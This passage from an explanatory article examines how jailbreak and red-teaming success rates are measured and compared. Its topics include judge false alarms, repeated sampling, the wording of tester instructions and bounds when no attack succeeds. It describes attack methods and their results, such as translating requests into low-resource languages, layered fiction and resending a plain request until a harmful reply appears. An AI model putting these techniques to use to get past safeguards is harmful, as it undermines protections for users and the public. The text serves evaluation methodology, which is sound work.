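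Comparisons within one study are much more reliable. The workers in *IH-Challenge* attacked GPT-5-Mini and the retrained GPT-5-Mini-R with the same kinds of goal, judge and pay system, so the fall in success rate from 36.2% to 11.7% is good evidence that retraining helped on those tasks. But OpenAI had trained GPT-5-Mini-R on the kinds of task that the workers attacked, so the improvement on other tasks may be smaller.

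OpenAI's other tests suggest the improvement was uneven. In one set of older conversations, GPT-5-Mini wrongly followed the user over the system prompt 16% of the time, compared with 5% for GPT-5-Mini-R. When the system prompt conflicted with a developer's instructions, both models failed 14% of the time.

### How a judge's mistakes change the result

Suppose two chatbots each break the rules in 5% of their replies, and the judge catches 90% of the violations by either one. The judge also wrongly flags 2% of the first chatbot's acceptable replies and 10% of the second's, perhaps because the second discusses a dangerous subject at length before declining to help.

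Each chatbot produces 50 violations in 1,000 replies. The judge catches 45 of them for each chatbot, but also wrongly flags 19 acceptable replies from the first and 95 from the second. The observed violation rates are therefore 6.4% and 14%, so the second chatbot looks more than twice as dangerous even though both have the same true rate of 5%. Collecting more replies would make these estimates more precise but would not correct the error.

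The general formula is:

observed rate = catch rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Researchers who know the judge's error rates can work backwards:

true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

For the second chatbot, this gives (0.14 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10), or 5%. The correction works only if researchers estimate the error rates separately for each chatbot, for example by checking a sample of its replies by hand. A single accuracy figure isn't enough. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge classifies 80% of each system's replies correctly, yet the observed rates average 46% and 60% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems.

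The choice of judge can change which of two models appears safer. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak that researchers tried on two older Claude models. With a rule-based judge, its success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%, which reversed the order.

The choice of judge can also change which attack looks best. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried eight automated attacks on three small open models, with 50 harmful requests. One attack translated the requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0% when judged by a program that looked only for phrases typical of a refusal, but 2.7% when judged by a language model that scored how specific and convincing the replies were. Much of the gap came from replies that gave no help but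 didn't refuse. When the researchers read 50 of the replies from one model, Vicuna, they found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

False alarms distort a measured success rate most when violations are rare. The remote workers succeeded on about 0.4% of attempts against GPT-5-Mini-R. A judge that caught 90% of violations and raised false alarms on 2% of acceptable replies would have reported a rate of about 2.4%, and about 85% of the violations it recorded would have been mistakes.

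### More attempts and repeated answers

Nguyen and colleagues also showed that the number of attempts can determine which attack has the higher success rate. In their main test on Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly reworded the request succeeded on 64% of requests, and one that hid the request in layers of fiction succeeded on 32%. But the rewording attack could get up to 25 replies for each request, while the fictional one got a single reply.

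The researchers then limited both attacks to five replies. The fictional attack's success rate rose to 66% and the rewording attack's fell to 16%. The new limit also reduced the rewording attack from five starting points to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal. The researchers didn't repeat the full experiment, so the percentages could vary between runs.

Sending the same request repeatedly can produce successes without a jailbreak. When Nguyen and colleagues sent the 50 requests to Llama 2, a 2023 model, once each and without disguise, none of their three judges counted any reply as a success. The researchers then sent each unchanged request 100 times, using the software's default setting for randomness. The search for refusal phrases counted at least one reply as a success for 100% of the requests, the trained classifier for 80% and the language model used as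 a judge for 50%. One of the researchers also read the replies and informally put the figure at about 42%.

The three judges' figures differ widely, partly because some replies were incoherent. A reply of scrambled words about the request counts as a success if the judge checks only for refusals. Even by the lowest estimate, though, someone with no technique could eventually have got an answer to about two in five requests by asking repeatedly.

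Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 plain requests 50 times each at a very high randomness setting, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier study by other researchers, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had an 88% success rate on the same model. The studies didn't use identical judges, so the five-point gap means little, but much of the jailbreak's apparent power may have come from the number of tries.

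Studies of non-experts rarely report how often a plain request succeeds when it is just repeated. The workers in *IH-Challenge* averaged about 33 attempts per task against GPT-5-Mini, but the paper doesn't report the result of sending one plain request 33 times. Without that baseline, it is hard to tell how much of the 36.2% success rate came from finding a better approach and how much from trying repeatedly.

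False alarms also accumulate. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of acceptable replies and its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one reply in 39.5% of sets of 50 that contain no real violation, and in about 28% of such sets of 33. A judge that seems accurate on individual replies can therefore be nearly useless for deciding whether a person ever succeeded on a task.

### The wording of the instructions

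Organisers can change a success rate by changing the instructions they give participants. In the 228 exercises and methods that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, the instructions ranged from a single line to several hundred words. Some gave no definition of harm, while others defined several categories in detail. The time available ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks.

Feffer and colleagues then tested the effect of instructions in a simulation. They took five sets of instructions that organisations including Anthropic, Meta and KAIST had written for human red-teamers. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and loss of autonomy) at three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. The same model used each version to write 100 attacks, which it refined against five open models. This produced 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 gave usable results. Another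 model judged the replies.

| Feature of the instructions | Success rate with it | Success rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 21.7% | 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm | 15.1% | 18.7% |

Models stood in for people throughout, so these percentages don't show how human red-teamers would respond. Feffer and colleagues suggest that a formal definition of harm may make the attacking model more likely to refuse. A person wouldn't refuse for that reason, and might do better with a clear definition or not read it. Examples could also help a model more than a person, because models are very good at imitating patterns in their instructions.

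The differences in the table are also observational, because the researchers didn't add or remove examples to test their effect. Each of the five original sets of instructions either had examples or didn't, and the rewritten versions didn't change that. The comparison is therefore between five documents that differ in many other ways, and thousands of attacks can't make up for having so few documents. The evidence on definitions is especially weak (p = 0.042).

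The researchers did assign the kind of harm and how detailed the instructions were. Success rates were 18.3% when the instructions named a broad category of harm, 16.1% when they named a narrower one and 17.3% when they also gave a specific example. The kind of harm mattered more than the level of detail. In the researchers' statistical model, a typical change in the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, while a typical change of target shifted them by about 1.31. If two teams ask testers to look for different harms and report slightly different rates for two chatbots, the choice of harm could account for the gap.

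Differences like those in the table could easily explain a gap between 15% and 20%, but not a tenfold gap between two studies. Feffer and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they conclude that a success rate can't be interpreted without its instructions. The instructions are still worth publishing, since doing so takes almost no effort.

### When nobody succeeds

If nobody gets a violation, the observed rate is zero, but the true rate may not be. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a standard rule from medical statistics to this problem. The highest rate that remains reasonably consistent with the result is the one that would make n failures in a row happen only 5% of the time. Setting the earlier formula for n failures, (1 − p)^n, equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of approximately:

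3 ÷ n

If 100 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be about 3%. With 520 failed attempts, the number of prompts in one widely used test set, it could still be about 0.57%.

The rule of three assumes independent attempts, but attempts by one person tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose 50 people make 20 attempts each and nobody succeeds. Treating these as 1,000 independent attempts gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the success rate. If all 50 were beginners who kept trying the same few ideas, the result is much weaker evidence about what other people could do than 1,000 independent attempts would be.

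Kaur adjusts for this kind of clustering by dividing the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per person and ρ is the correlation between the results of one person's attempts. ρ is 0 if those results are no more alike than the results of different people, and 1 if each person either always succeeds or always fails.

| Correlation between one person's attempts | Effective number of attempts | Approximate upper bound |
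|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 345 | 0.9% |
| 0.5 | 95 | 3.2% |
| 1 | 50 | 6% |

These adjusted bounds are only approximate, and Kaur recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation directly. Researchers also can't use a study with no successes to estimate how strongly successes cluster by person, so they would have to take an estimate from a weaker target or report the bound for several plausible values.

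Kaur takes a stricter view of people who learn as they go. If someone revises each prompt in response to the last refusal, the whole series counts as one trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts. The 50 people in the example would then provide 50 trials, and the upper bound of about 6% would apply to the chance that another person like them succeeds within 20 attempts, which is usually what a study of non-experts is meant to measure.

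A failed attack is also weak evidence of safety if the attackers would have failed against almost any model. Kaur's framework quantifies this, using made-up rates. Suppose a test finds a violation in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the test finds nothing, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were. But if the rate for safe models is 85%, finding nothing lowers the odds by only a third.

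Researchers who report that beginners couldn't break a new chatbot should show that similar beginners could break a weaker one. In *IH-Challenge*, the 36.2% success rate against GPT-5-Mini shows that the workers could break a model that was weak enough.

A result of no violations applies only to the kinds of attack that people tried, so replaying old prompts against a new model doesn't show how often new prompts would work.

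### Who takes part, what they earn and what they share

People who volunteer for a contest are likely to be keener and more skilled than the public, and organisers can add to this bias when they choose whom to count. In the September 2025 contest that Bozdemir and colleagues analysed, the 217 "active" players were those who had solved at least one challenge, so the share who completed the introductory challenge was bound to be high, at about 98%. Of all 504 people who registered, about 42% completed it, though some of the others may never have tried.

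Pay affects how long people keep trying, so a flat fee and a bounty could produce very different success rates from equally skilled people. If every attempt had a 1.5% chance of success, the workers' average against GPT-5-Mini, someone who stopped after five attempts would have about a 7% chance of succeeding, and someone who made 33 would have about a 39% chance. Both rates would be accurate, but the bounty would better show what a motivated person could do.

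Sharing solutions can raise the rate even more. Suppose seventeen people attack the same target and each has a 10% chance of succeeding alone. If they work separately, the average success rate is 10%. If the first to succeed tells everyone else how, all seventeen succeed whenever any of them does, and the average rate becomes 83%. That figure measures how often a group finds a working attack, which is reasonable to measure because people share jailbreaks on forums, but it badly overstates what one person could do alone.

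### Models and rules that change

A provider can update a chatbot without changing its name or telling the people testing it. If half of a study's participants succeed 30% of the time before an update and the other half succeed 10% of the time after it, the published rate of 20% matches neither version. The problem is worse if the researchers test novices before the update and experts after it, because the update's effect will look like an effect of skill. Researchers can reduce the risk by testing both groups at the same time, or by using a dated version of the model if the provider offers one.

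Repeating the same test later doesn't necessarily make the results comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the new model on the old test, in which case a better score may not mean that the model is safer. Events can also change while keeping the same name. DEF CON's contest did so between 2023 and 2024, so comparing its results from those years can't show whether chatbots became safer.

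Written rules also change, so Chouldechova and colleagues used an old version of OpenAI's usage policy to check ten requests about political activities from another team's study. That team had reported a success rate of over 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now outdated, and had treated the successes as breaches of OpenAI's policy. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering only one of the ten requests would clearly have broken the policy. Seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Several asked whether the model could do something but didn't ask it to do it.

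### What a study needs to report

Many published results lack basic counts. Kaur reviewed nine public documents about advanced AI models and found only one result that gave both the exact number of harmful outcomes and the exact total. Exact counts can still be hard to use if the unit is unclear. In its report on Claude 2, a 2023 model, Anthropic stated that 4 of 328 prompts produced a reply more harmful than a reference refusal. But Anthropic generated five replies to each prompt, so the share of all 1,640 replies that were harmful is unknown.

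Other researchers need the following facts to decide whether they can compare a success rate with their own:

- the rule for success, including the date of any company policy and how the judge scored borderline replies
- every goal, how the researchers chose it and the results for each one
- the exact target, with its model version, system prompt, filters, interface and test dates, and any known updates during the study
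- how the researchers recruited people, how much practice those people had at attacking AI, and how many signed up, started and finished
- the full instructions, with any examples, feedback or tools that participants received
- the pay and prizes, and whether participants could share solutions
- the limits on time and attempts, and when each person who never succeeded stopped trying
- the number of successes and the total for attempts, tasks and people, preferably with an anonymous log that links each attempt to a person and a task
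- the judge's catch rate and false-alarm rate for each target, based on a hand-checked sample that includes replies nobody reported as violations
- the success rate of a plain request repeated as many times as participants were allowed to try, and the same participants' or similar people's results against a weaker target
- a margin of error that allows for repeated attempts by the same person or, if nobody succeeded, an upper bound and the unit it applies to
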